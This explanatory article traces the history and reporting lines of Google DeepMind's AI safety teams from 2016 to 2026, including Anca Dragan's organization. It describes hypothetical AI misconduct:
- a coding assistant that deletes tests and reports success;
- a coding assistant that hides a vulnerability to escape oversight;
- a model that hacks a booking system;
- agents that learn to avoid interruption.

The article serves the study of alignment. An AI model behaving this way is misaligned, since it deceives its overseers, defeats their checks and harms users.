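# Google DeepMind's AI Safety and Alignment organization, created in 2024 under Anca Dragan

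## Google's AI safety teams before 2024

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Google's Gemini models, announced its AI Safety and Alignment organization in February 2024 under Anca Dragan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The organization included researchers who study the risks of future AI systems and people who make the current Gemini models safe to use. Some of the researchers had worked at the laboratory for years, in teams with different names and leads.

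### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. A single AGI system could draft a contract, debug a website and plan a chemistry experiment.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Geoffrey Irving, who led one of DeepMind's safety teams, described it to TIME magazine as "making the machines do what we want". For example, if a programmer tells a coding assistant to make a failing program pass its tests, an aligned assistant repairs the program, while a misaligned one might delete the tests and report success. Researchers call harm misalignment when the AI itself acts against its developers' intentions, and misuse when a person directs the AI to cause the harm, for instance by asking a chatbot for code to break into a hospital's computers. Training a model to refuse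 dangerous requests gives some protection against misuse, but does little about a model that works against its developers without being asked.

Developers first train a language model on very large datasets, then put it through post-training, which shapes how it behaves and what it refuses. In a common form of post-training, people choose the better of two answers, and developers train the model to give answers like the chosen ones. The model learns, for example, to decline requests for bomb-making instructions.

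Post-training can also fail in ways that matter to AGI researchers. In 2026 Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast about Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. Its developers had trained it mostly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After they trained it on poetry, it stayed inoffensive on factual questions but readily wrote racist poems. Irving took this as a warning that good behaviour in one domain may not carry over to another. When his interviewer objected that Sparrow was far weaker than today's models, Irving accepted that generalization may improve with capability, but he thought developers were relying on it too much. He was recalling a single model and gave no measurements, but his account shows why people who study future systems might want to work with those who train present ones.

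### DeepMind's first safety group

Until 2023 Google had two large AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman launched DeepMind in 2010 to build general AI, and Google bought the London company in 2014. Google Brain began in 2011 inside X, Google's unit for experimental projects, to explore what modern AI could do for Google's products. According to Google DeepMind's published history, Brain invented the Transformer, the network design behind almost all large language models.

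Rohin Shah, who later led DeepMind's Alignment team, has dated the company's AGI safety team to 2016. Reports from that year are consistent with the date but don't establish the month. Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016) announced a joint result by DeepMind's Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. If a human operator keeps stopping such a system, it may learn to take the interruptions into account, and perhaps to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong looked for a way to let an overseer interrupt the system repeatedly without teaching it to account for the interruptions or avoid them.

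In November 2016, Business Insider India reported in *DeepMind has hired AI safety experts to protect us from dangerous machines* that Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega had joined an AI safety group at DeepMind. The outlet could not establish when the group had formed and did not name a head. Leike's website indicated that the research concerned how to design or learn a good objective for an AI system and how to give the system incentives to act in people's interests.

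### Alignment and Scalable Alignment

By 2022 DeepMind had a larger unit, Technical AGI Safety, which included the Alignment team, led by Shah, and the Scalable Alignment team, led by Irving. *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* (Shah and Irving, 2022) advertised jobs that May, all in London. Shah and Irving wrote that, very roughly, the Alignment team would generate approaches and Scalable Alignment would make them work on the strongest models available.

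The Alignment team ran many small projects at once. To start one, a researcher had to persuade a manager that it would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) and then find enough colleagues to join. Every project needed a written or spoken explanation of how it would reduce that risk. Members disagreed about many other things, and the team encouraged them to debate their differences.

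In early 2023 several people ran parts of its work:

- Mary Phuong led capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do dangerous things.
- Vladimir Mikulik led mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a model's internal computations how it produces its answers.
- Tom Everitt led research on causality and the incentives of AI agents.
- Shah himself led work on goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads it astray in new situations.
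- Krakovna, from the group of 2016, ran outreach to the rest of DeepMind.

This mixture reflected the team's view of how AGI could become dangerous. The team expected AGI to come from scaling up existing models and post-training them on human feedback. Such a system might learn to exploit flaws in how people scored it, or learn the wrong goal, and then seek power while hiding what it was doing. Most of the team's projects aimed to detect this by looking inside the model or checking whether it had gained dangerous capabilities. The team presented this as its own view, without DeepMind's official endorsement.

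*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) reviewed work from 2023 and early 2024. One interpretability project examined how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), answers multiple-choice questions. The researchers learned a good deal about how the model gets from "knowing" the right answer to naming the corresponding letter, which showed that methods developed on small models could work on a much larger one. Another project explained grokking, in which some networks suddenly improve on unfamiliar test cases long after nearly mastering their training examples. Shah and colleagues found the explanation compelling, but wrote that their hope of using it to improve safety had mostly not been fulfilled.

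Scalable Alignment ran fewer, larger projects, mostly on language models. Its central problem was how people can supervise an AI whose work they cannot fully check. The team planned to use AI to help human supervisors, including models that criticize their own answers, and to make a model's explanations match the reasoning that produced its output. It also planned to attack its own models to find failures that ordinary use would miss, a practice called red teaming. Shah and Irving argued that none of these would be enough alone. For example, if a model's explanations did not match its reasoning, it could reach a decision first and generate a plausible justification afterwards.

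In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Filan (2022) discussed three of the resulting projects with Irving. In one, researchers used language models to find flaws in language models. The second, GopherCite, was meant to make a model support its claims with citations, and the third concerned how uncertain a model should be about the quality of an answer.

The "debate" in Filan's title refers to Irving's best-known proposal. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning side. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, which would make honesty the winning strategy. In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time (a modest amount of checking) can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

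Real debaters are not perfect. Irving told 80,000 Hours about an experiment that Beth Barnes had run at OpenAI, his previous employer, in which people debated physics problems before a human judge who did not know the answers. One winning tactic was to build a long, false argument whose mistake neither side could locate, so the honest debater could only object that there was a flaw somewhere.

DeepMind's researchers were still working on this difficulty in 2023. Shah and colleagues explain that a new protocol, doubly-efficient debate, let an honest debater prove its case with limited computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computation. But the computation the honest debater needed grew with the length of an argument that a human could judge, which may be enormous for hard questions. The researchers wanted the computation to depend instead on the shorter argument an AI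 could judge, but did not yet have a protocol that achieved this.

The research required human participants as well as models, so the team recruited cognitive scientists to run experiments. It also worked closely with DeepMind's Ethics and Society unit and Allan Dafoe's Strategy and Governance group. Irving's responsibilities therefore included questions about language models already in use. According to his biography on the website of LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety organization, his team worked on both AGI safety broadly and the safety of large language models specifically.

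### The merger of April 2023

On 20 April 2023, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced that DeepMind and the Brain team would merge into one unit, Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis. Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, described the change as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told his staff that the laboratory had to work faster and simplify how it made decisions.

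Both executives promised, in these or similar words, to develop AI "safely and responsibly", but gave much more detail about other matters. Hassabis named a vice president of product, a new member of the research leadership, and a scientific board that would oversee the unit's research. He did not mention the Alignment or Scalable Alignment team, or say who would be responsible for safety research in the combined laboratory. This omission is weak evidence about the safety work, since his note was short and promised staff more information about their own teams. The two teams continued through 2023.

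Pichai and Hassabis announced in *Google DeepMind* that "responsible AI" would be among the subjects staying with Google Research, a separate division under James Manyika. Pichai also asked Jeff Dean, Google's new chief scientist, to lead work on a series of powerful multimodal models, which handle images and other material as well as text. Google released them as Gemini. The company's Responsible AI researchers and the developers of its most important models therefore worked in different divisions for about a year, until Google decided to move the Responsible AI team into DeepMind. UKTN's *Google to merge Responsible AI with DeepMind team* reported that the team's researchers would then work directly with those building products such as Gemini.

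Less is on record about who at Google DeepMind made the first Gemini models safe for release. In 2024, Shah and colleagues mentioned a Gemini Safety team and described its job as safety training for current models, but gave no founding date or earlier lead. The Alignment researchers mostly avoided such work. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) recall that they stayed away from current priorities for Gemini because these took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. They have since changed their approach, but in 2023 the separation was partly the researchers' own choice, and reorganizing the teams would not by itself have ended it.

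### Geoffrey Irving's departure

On 5 February 2024 the British government announced that Irving would become research director of its AI Safety Institute, which had begun testing advanced models before their release. Hogarth (2024), the institute's chair, wrote in the progress report *AI Safety Institute* that Irving had led Scalable Alignment, and called that team Google DeepMind's "AGI-focused safety team". The description is too broad, since Shah's team also worked on AGI safety. In an online profile from his time at DeepMind, Irving wrote that he led "some of" its technical AGI safety work.

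Irving was still at Google DeepMind when his departure was announced. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) described him as a current DeepMind researcher, and he says in *Why I joined AISI* that he started at the institute in April 2024. His departure was announced in the same month as Dragan's organization, and he started his new job after both announcements.

Irving wrote that he left because he thought progress on safety was too slow compared with progress in AI, and because few senior technical researchers were helping governments coordinate a response. He was also uneasy about safety work inside companies, which he wrote makes AI safer but also speeds up its development. He thought the benefits outweighed the risks in many cases, but he found this hard to live with day to day. He did not give the reorganization as a reason.

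### The start of 2024

At the beginning of 2024, Shah and Irving still led separate teams, and Dafoe's group worked on strategy and governance. Some of their work overlapped. For example, the Alignment team and the Strategy and Governance team both worked on capability evaluations. Other colleagues handled Gemini's safety, and a separate Responsibility team assessed models' risks and effects on society. The Responsible AI researchers were still part of Google Research, not Google DeepMind.

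## The February 2024 announcement and Anca Dragan's appointment

On 21 February 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google DeepMind had created Dragan's organization. The organization combined existing safety teams with new groups of researchers and engineers who specialized in generative AI.

### What Google disclosed

The organization would build safeguards into Gemini models, both those already in use and those still under development. Innovation Village listed the organization's near-term aims as preventing misleading medical advice, ensuring child safety and stopping activities that increase bias and injustice. Even a chatbot without advanced abilities could cause this kind of harm, for example by telling a parent the wrong dose of a child's medicine.

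Google also said that the organization would include a team for AGI safety, which reporters compared with OpenAI's Superalignment group.

According to WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024), Dragan described several protections, though DeepMind did not promise a flawless model. Developers would account for biases in training data and monitor models in use to catch failures, and models would ask people to confirm important decisions.

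Google did not say how many people it would hire. CXOToday complained that the company also gave no details of how the organization would work or which roles it would add. Without this information, outsiders could not tell how much of the organization was new.

### Dragan's appointment

Google had chosen Dragan by December 2023. In *Optimized Misalignment*, a talk recorded by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Dragan (2023) said she had "signed up to be director for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind". FAR.AI dates the talk 9 December 2023, more than ten weeks before TechCrunch's report.

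FAR.AI seems to have swapped this talk's title with that of a later one. The 2023 talk is about errors in models of human behaviour, while *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) is about optimized misalignment. The dates still fit what she said. She presented the job as news in the talk dated December 2023, and in the one dated 24 October 2024 she said she had held it for "almost a year".

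Dragan's job covered current generative AI, the models that would follow it and long-term risks. She expected to work closely with DeepMind's responsibility staff. She also said that DeepMind was investing more in safety, including by building a larger group in the San Francisco Bay Area, where she would work.

Dragan told the same audience that she was "taking a leave" from her professorship at Berkeley, but TechCrunch reported in February that she was splitting her time between DeepMind and the university, and WinBuzzer also described a dual role. Both accounts could be true, since professors on leave often keep running their laboratories and supervising students. In October 2024 she still spoke of running an institute and holding an appointment in psychology. *Anca D. Dragan*, an online list of her publications, gives Berkeley as her affiliation and includes new papers up to October 2025.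 This suggests that she continued her academic research, but it doesn't show how she divided her time.

### Whether the AGI team was new

TechCrunch described the AGI safety team as a new group in the United States that would work alongside Scalable Alignment in London. In August 2024, however, Google DeepMind's AGI safety researchers wrote that they had "evolved into" the AGI Safety and Alignment team since their last post. A copy of their text on Longterm Wiki links "our last post" to Shah and Irving's 2022 job advertisement for the Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams. The researchers thus saw the new team as a continuation of the two London teams.

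Their research supports this, since the AGI team was still working in 2024 on debate, the method Irving had brought to Scalable Alignment. The August post also listed only one AGI team in Dragan's organization, with no separate American group.

Dragan's recruiting in the Bay Area probably explains the difference. Google could truthfully have told reporters about a new group in the United States, even though the group would join researchers who had studied AGI safety for years. It is unclear whether the Bay Area recruits formed their own team, or when Scalable Alignment stopped operating separately.

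### Dragan's research on human goals

Dragan came to alignment through robotics. For her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, she worked on robots that watch people and infer their goals. In one demonstration, a Microsoft Kinect camera tracked her movements while a robot followed them and tried to work out which object she wanted it to pick up.

She then started a laboratory at Berkeley and spent one day a week for six years at Waymo, the self-driving car company that shares a parent company with Google. *Anca Dragan*, an undated biography, says she advised Waymo's prediction and planning team. There she had to ask what it means for a car to drive well. For instance, crossing double lines is illegal in California, but Dragan pointed out that passengers would sometimes want the car to cross them. Programmers would struggle to write down every such exception, or to define a comfortable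 ride.

At Berkeley, she and her students therefore tried to get machines to learn their objectives from people. Researchers call the objective a reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is. In Dragan's approach, the true reward function exists only in a person's head, and the machine treats what the person says and does as evidence about it.

One of the students was Rohin Shah, who worked on the problem of a cleaning robot that enters a room and finds a house of cards. Nobody has told the robot to leave the cards alone, but the fact that they are still standing is a clue that someone cares about them.

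To learn from such evidence, a machine needs a human model, an assumption about how people's wishes lead to their behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people are "noisily rational", which means that they tend to choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. If R(A) and R(B) are the values of two options, a simple version of the model is:

P(person chooses A) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

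If A is worth one unit more than B, the person chooses A about 73% of the time. If the difference is two units, they choose it about 88% of the time. The machine estimates the values from many such choices.

Dragan said in 2023 that this model was useful but "completely wrong" about people. She had co-authored *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), which examined how accurate a human model has to be. In theory, some tiny errors in the human model can make the inferred reward function disastrously wrong.

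Her group also found, more encouragingly, that a better human model guarantees a better estimate of the reward if human behaviour is log-concave in the reward's parameters. This means the logarithm of the probability of a person's action never curves upwards as those parameters change. Dragan thought real people probably do not meet this condition, though they come close.

In an undated statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Anca Dragan* page, Dragan wrote that she was "highly skeptical" that current progress would lead to general AI anytime soon, but worried that capable but narrow AI tools could have catastrophic side effects.

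### The case for a single organization

Dragan told TechCrunch that work on present harms and work on catastrophic risks often use the same techniques. This argument justifies a single organization only if progress against one kind of harm helps with the other, and if researchers share that progress more effectively in one organization than in separate ones.

Dragan's October 2024 talk supports the technical premise that minor and severe failures can have the same cause. She used the term "optimized misalignment" for cases in which an AI learns the wrong goal and pursues it competently. Current models already learn slightly wrong goals. For example, if people give higher ratings to answers with a few emojis, post-training may produce a model that puts emojis everywhere.

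She then described how a similar error could become dangerous in a coding assistant, using an example from Shah:

1. Developers reward the assistant when Google puts its code into use. Human reviewers miss some subtle faults, so the assistant learns to produce code that gets accepted, whether or not the code does what people want.
2. The developers come to trust the assistant and ask it to help with AI research. They give it more permissions and stop checking every change.
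3. The assistant can now get more code accepted by hiding a vulnerability in Google's codebase, which later lets it release code without oversight.

Dragan said that people often object to this story by arguing that an assistant clever enough to plan the attack would surely understand that nobody wants it. She agreed that it probably would. When she began working on alignment, she had worried that a robot would not know to spare the house of cards, but Gemini could now answer that question. Her concern was that developers do not know how to make a model pursue what it knows people want. They still train it on people's ratings, which can be wrong.

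Asking the model directly is not yet a reliable alternative. In one of Dragan's examples, when she asked for a yes or no with an explanation, a model rejected the idea of making people merely think they were happy. It approved the idea when she asked for only a yes or no.

A model that knows people would disapprove also has a reason to hide what it is doing. If it believed that people wanted endless code, it would have no reason to hide its actions, and people could correct it. Dragan's argument here assumes that developers have trained models to ask for oversight of important decisions.

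Dragan thought this particular risk would remain small unless future models could pursue a goal coherently in situations unlike their training. She gave several ways they might acquire this ability. For instance, a model that learns to predict what people write might also learn to plan as people do, and later training could direct that planning towards the wrong goal.

This is a good reason to expect some techniques to help with both present and future harms. A method that stopped models from learning the wrong goal from human ratings could reduce the emojis and prevent the attack on the codebase. But the coding assistant hides its attack, so developers could fix every fault that users can see, such as too many emojis, and still miss it. Dragan's example also covers only one of the four kinds of threat she listed. The others were misuse, accidents and systemic risks.

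### Uncertainty estimates as a test

One technique Dragan mentioned to TechCrunch was uncertainty estimation, which shows developers where a model's knowledge has gaps. AGI researchers at DeepMind had already worked on a version for current models. Sebastian Farquhar was lead author of *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which showed how to predict false answers using semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when someone asks the same question repeatedly. For example, if a chatbot gives a different dose for the same medicine each time, it is probably guessing.

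Researchers at Google DeepMind said that by August 2024 other Google teams were developing this work further. The researchers also regarded it as a very simple form of cross-examination, a technique for catching dishonest AI debaters in contradictions. This supports Dragan's claim, because the same idea served both researchers concerned with AGI and teams elsewhere at Google. But it would not catch a model that told the same lie every time.

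Dragan wanted future systems to account for uncertainty about people's goals as well as about facts. Developers usually train a model on one best estimate of the reward function. If a little persuasion helped users during training, the model might rate a lot of persuasion as even better, without evidence for this. Dragan suggested that a system should instead keep track of many possible reward functions, so that it could represent its uncertainty about whether people wanted more persuasion. The AGI researchers also planned to study uncertainty estimation for situations unlike a model's training.

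Dragan acknowledged that this does not help when human feedback is wrong in a consistent way. In one of her examples, a user asks a model to book a table at a full restaurant. The model hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees only the reservation and gives the model a good rating. If this kept happening, the model would become more confident in the wrong goal.

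Uncertainty estimation therefore partly supports Dragan's technical premise. The general idea applies to both present and future systems, but detecting a made-up dose of medicine and discovering what people want are different problems, and solving one may do little to solve the other.

A member of the AGI team in Dragan's organization was more doubtful about the overlap. In a reply to a comment on the review by Shah and colleagues, the researcher wrote that most of the work needed for safety in practice "has little relevance" to typical AGI safety problems, especially misalignment. The researcher guessed that the team's research would progress about ten times more slowly if it did only safety work that it could test and use on current models. The researcher still thought some practical work was worthwhile, because it could reveal problems the team would not otherwise have thought of.

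By July 2026 the AGI team had moved closer to Dragan's position. Shah and Farquhar wrote that current models were probably similar enough to future systems capable of greatly speeding up AI research, so progress in aligning current models had a good chance of carrying over directly to them.

There is less evidence that the researchers needed a single organization to share their methods. Farquhar collaborated with people outside Google on his work on false answers, and teams elsewhere in the company were able to adopt it. Methods can therefore spread without a common director, though having one might make this faster or more frequent.

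## Who reported to whom, from 2024 to 2026

By August 2024, six months after it was announced, Dragan's organization had three teams. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) worked on severe risks from advanced AI. Gemini Safety worked on current models, and Voices of All in Alignment looked for ways to align models with people whose values and viewpoints differ.

ASAT had two halves. AGI Alignment researched how to oversee, understand and align advanced systems. Frontier Safety tested models for dangerous capabilities and developed the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's published procedure for detecting such capabilities and deciding on protections.

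| Unit | Part of | Leaders named in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety and Alignment organization | Google DeepMind | Anca Dragan |
| AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) | Dragan's organization | Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, with Shane Legg as executive sponsor |
| AGI Alignment | ASAT | No separate head named |
| Frontier Safety | ASAT | No separate head named |
| Gemini Safety | Dragan's organization | No separate head named |
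| Voices of All in Alignment | Dragan's organization | No separate head named |

This outline comes from ASAT's researchers, who described their own team in more detail than the neighbouring ones. They had no particular reason to list the managers of Gemini Safety and Voices of All, though both teams presumably had them.

### Leaders within ASAT

Dragan led the whole organization and also belonged to ASAT's four-person leadership team. ASAT listed the same four leaders when it advertised jobs in early 2025, again with Legg as executive sponsor.

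Neither list shows how the four divided the work. Shah almost certainly ran AGI Alignment, since he had led the older Alignment team and still decided which projects went ahead. In early 2025 ASAT's members still mostly chose their own projects, as the Alignment team had in 2022, but they had to convince Shah. On Frontier Safety, managers assigned people to particular tasks somewhat more often.

Shah also guessed that his views determined about half of ASAT's priorities. He called the number "completely made up", and attributed his influence to formal authority, persuasion and deference from colleagues. His estimate covered all of ASAT, so he probably had a say in Frontier Safety's work as well, but that doesn't mean everyone on that team reported to him.

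Dafoe seems to have helped lead ASAT while running a separate group outside it. He had led DeepMind's Strategy and Governance group before the reorganization, and in early 2025 Shah still mentioned "Allan Dafoe's team" as an example of governance work outside the technical AGI safety team. Orr's responsibilities are not clear from either list.

These leaders had smaller groups under them. AGI Alignment had subteams for subjects such as mechanistic interpretability and the oversight of systems that people cannot fully check, and ASAT had a small engineering team that maintained computing tools for its researchers. Most of the jobs ASAT advertised in 2025 could be based in San Francisco, Mountain View or London, and possibly New York, which suggests it was one team spread over several offices.

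### Dragan's own manager

Dragan's direct manager is not publicly known. Her organization was part of Google DeepMind, so her chain of command must have led, possibly through other executives, to Demis Hassabis, who ran the laboratory until August 2026.

Legg is the obvious candidate, but the evidence is weak. ASAT's researchers named him as the executive sponsor of ASAT, not of Dragan's whole organization. An executive sponsor is a senior person who backs a team, for example by arguing for its budget or helping it settle a dispute with another department, but who need not manage anyone on it.

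Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026) goes further and states that Legg "leads" the laboratory's technical AGI safety teams. If this is literally true, Shah and perhaps Dragan worked under him by September 2026. But the article also lists Hassabis as "CEO and Chair" shortly after reporting that Google had abolished DeepMind's chief executive post, so it may use "leads" loosely for Legg's sponsorship.

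In early 2025, Shah argued that Google took AGI safety seriously, and pointed out that the Frontier Safety Framework had needed more than "a quick approval from Demis and Shane". The framework applied to all of Google, so the team had to persuade people in other parts of the company. Shah evidently thought Hassabis and Legg were the people who could approve such a policy within DeepMind, but their approval did not bind the rest of Google.

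Shah also acknowledged that Google's bureaucracy sometimes tried to block things for silly reasons. When the matter was important, the team took it to someone more senior. He did not say who. He thought such disputes were uncommon for any one researcher and did little damage to productivity.

### Review councils

Google DeepMind also had two review groups that were separate from its management structure. Its undated web page *Responsibility & Safety* describes both. The page mentions continuing updates to the Frontier Safety Framework, so the text probably dates from 2025 or later.

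The Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's published commitments on AI. Its co-chairs are Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility. The council also advises research and product teams on the work likely to have the greatest impact.

Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, which focuses on extreme risks from powerful future systems and works closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council under Ibrahim and King. Google DeepMind does not publish a list of cases, but as an illustration, a partnership to use AI in hospitals would naturally go to the Responsibility and Safety Council, and a model that might be able to conduct AI research without supervision would go to Legg's council.

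Much else about the councils is not public, including their full membership and whether Dragan or Shah belonged to either. It is also unclear whether they could stop a project or a model release, or could only advise and leave the decision to the executives who ran the laboratory. A veto would give safety staff a way to challenge a product schedule without depending on their own managers.

Legg both sponsored the AGI safety team and led the council responsible for extreme risks. This could help the team's researchers, but it also made the council less independent of them. If ASAT tested a model and wrongly concluded that it was safe, Legg would be reviewing the work of a team he sponsored.

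### Teams outside the organization in 2024

Many people who worked on safety at Google were outside Dragan's organization. King's Responsibility team was the most prominent example at DeepMind. Shah also mentioned teams outside ASAT that improved training on human feedback or made models more robust, and he considered their research clearly relevant to AGI safety.

In April 2024, Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He was also moving Google Research's remaining model-building teams to DeepMind.

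Pichai did not say who at DeepMind would manage the newcomers. They could have joined King's team or Dragan's organization, or kept their own managers. When ASAT's researchers described Dragan's organization four months later, they did not list a Responsible AI team, so the teams probably did not join it as a single unit. Individual members could still have gone to Gemini Safety or Voices of All.

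Pichai wrote that Google had recently moved some other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety team, where it was investing more in testing AI. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* describes what was probably one of these moves. Google split up RESIN, a team of about 30 people, after its founder, Jen Gennai, left her post as director of responsible innovation. A company spokesperson said that 90% of the team, which would be about 27 people, went to Trust and Safety and the rest stayed where they were.

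Trust and Safety fights abuse of Google's services. At the time it belonged to Global Affairs, the division that also handles lobbying and public policy. After the 2024 changes, Google had responsibility staff both in Global Affairs and at DeepMind, near the people who built its models.

### Koray Kavukcuoglu takes over DeepMind

In early August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, would lead the laboratory as senior vice president and report to Pichai. Hassabis gave up day-to-day management and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

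Pichai wrote that Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the teams responsible for the Gemini app and for outside developers. Hassabis wrote that it was critical to get the next steps towards AGI right. Neither man mentioned Dragan, Legg, or the safety teams.

Kavukcuoglu now led the whole laboratory, so Dragan's chain of command most likely ran up to him instead of Hassabis, and from him to Pichai. This is inferred from the company's structure, since neither memo set out a reporting line for safety. That omission does not mean that Google had taken the safety organization out of DeepMind or left it without a senior manager.

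For Gemini Safety, the change was probably gradual. Google had already made Kavukcuoglu its chief AI architect in the summer of 2025, and oversight of Gemini passed to him over time, according to *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. A Google employee told Bloomberg that Pichai and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin were often on the floor where people worked on Gemini, but that Hassabis was rarely there. Hassabis wrote that the models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while". People working on Gemini's safety had probably been dealing with Kavukcuoglu's managers well before August.

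Hassabis could still advise DeepMind's leaders, but he no longer managed them. The AGI safety researchers may have had more to lose from this change. Hassabis had founded DeepMind with Legg, and Shah thought both men had taken AGI safety seriously since 2010, when an interest in it could harm a researcher's reputation.

Staff were unsure how much influence he would keep. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling of Google's DeepMind* (2026) reports that employees in London asked whether his new job was a promotion or a demotion. An engineer said that reactions were "very mixed" and that some colleagues wondered whether he would eventually leave the company.

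Kavukcuoglu took over while Google was under pressure to move faster. In a memo to staff, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, he wrote that DeepMind's mission to build AI responsibly had not changed. He said his "primary focus" was finding the clearest path to delivering Gemini's planned models, and called for "absolute intention and velocity". One of those models, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was already months late.

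If a safety team found a serious fault a week before a release, Kavukcuoglu might have to decide whether to delay a model that he was also responsible for delivering. Hassabis had faced the same conflict, since he too was in charge of both safety and Gemini. But Kavukcuoglu began the job with a model that was behind schedule and instructions to speed up.

The change also shifted power from London to California. Kavukcuoglu had moved to Google's headquarters in Mountain View earlier in 2026, while Hassabis stayed in London. The Straits Times reported that working on two continents had complicated decisions and frustrated researchers since the 2023 merger. Dragan was based in the San Francisco Bay Area, so she was probably closer to the new chief than to the old one, while safety researchers in London were closer to Hassabis.

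### The Responsibility team leaves DeepMind

Later in August, news emerged that Google would move King's team out of DeepMind and into Global Affairs. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) gave the team's size as about 90 people and described the move as part of a wider reorganization in early September.

Most of the available detail comes from an article by Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, who saw the internal email announcing the change. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) summarizes her report. The team tested Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon, and studied chatbots' psychological effects on users.

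Employees had two main worries:

- **Access.** They told managers that they would know less about what the Gemini teams were building. A tester who hears about a new feature only shortly before its release has little time to find its faults, and the developers have little time to fix them.
- **Independence.** Their new division represented Google's interests to governments. If the testers found that a model was dangerous while their colleagues were telling lawmakers that Google's safeguards worked, the finding would be awkward for the division they belonged to.

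Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* described similar fears, including that the team would become worse at detecting threats. Some members asked to join research groups that were staying at DeepMind, but managers refused, according to Shopifreaks. Shopifreaks is an e-commerce newsletter that was repeating another outlet's reporting, so this detail deserves some caution.

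Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. That argument is reasonable if Trust and Safety was still in Global Affairs, as it had been in 2024, because the people who tested Gemini could then work more easily with those who dealt with abuse on YouTube or in Search. But closer ties would not resolve the worry about access. Access would depend on practical arrangements, such as whether the testers could still examine unreleased models without asking the developers for permission each time.

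The transfer could make the team more independent in one respect, because its members would no longer ultimately answer to Kavukcuoglu, who had to deliver Gemini, but to someone in Global Affairs who did not build models. This would help only if the team kept its access and its new managers were willing to pass on unwelcome results.

King co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council as DeepMind's vice president for responsibility. It is not clear whether she remained co-chair after the move or DeepMind replaced her. If she went to Global Affairs with her team and remained co-chair, someone from outside the laboratory would be helping to run its main review group.

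The reports concerned King's team, not Dragan's organization. Posts by two departing researchers indicate that the AGI safety team was still at DeepMind in late August. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) quotes Josh Engels, who wrote on 12 September that he had left "Google DeepMind's AGI safety team" three weeks earlier to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two days later, Bilal Chughtai announced that he had recently resigned from DeepMind, where he had worked on AGI safety and alignment. Both gave the dangers of advanced AI as their reason, and Engels said he had enjoyed his work at DeepMind, so their departures are not evidence of a dispute about the reorganization.

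### Whether the same people moved twice

The evidence on the two transfers does not establish that Google brought its responsibility staff into DeepMind in 2024 and moved the same staff out in 2026.

DeepMind already had a Responsibility team at the start of 2024, before the staff from Google Research arrived, so the team that Google moved in 2026 predates those newcomers. Some of them may have joined King's team over the next two years, given how similar their work was. Others may have joined different teams or left Google. Pichai gave no names or numbers in 2024, so the two groups can't be compared, even by size.

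The RESIN employees are a third group. Google sent most of them to Trust and Safety, not DeepMind, and they were already in Global Affairs when King's team was due to arrive. The transfers of 2024 and 2026 therefore involved, at most, some of the same people.

### Dragan's position in late 2026

Dragan's position in late 2026 is uncertain. The clearest evidence that she led the organization is older. ASAT's researchers described her as the organization's head in August 2024, and she was still on ASAT's leadership team in early 2025.

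Dragan was an author of the 2024 review, but only Shah and Farquhar signed the AGI safety team's July 2026 update. She may have changed jobs, but it is equally possible that she did not help write the update. A director responsible for several teams would not necessarily sign a research summary from one of them.

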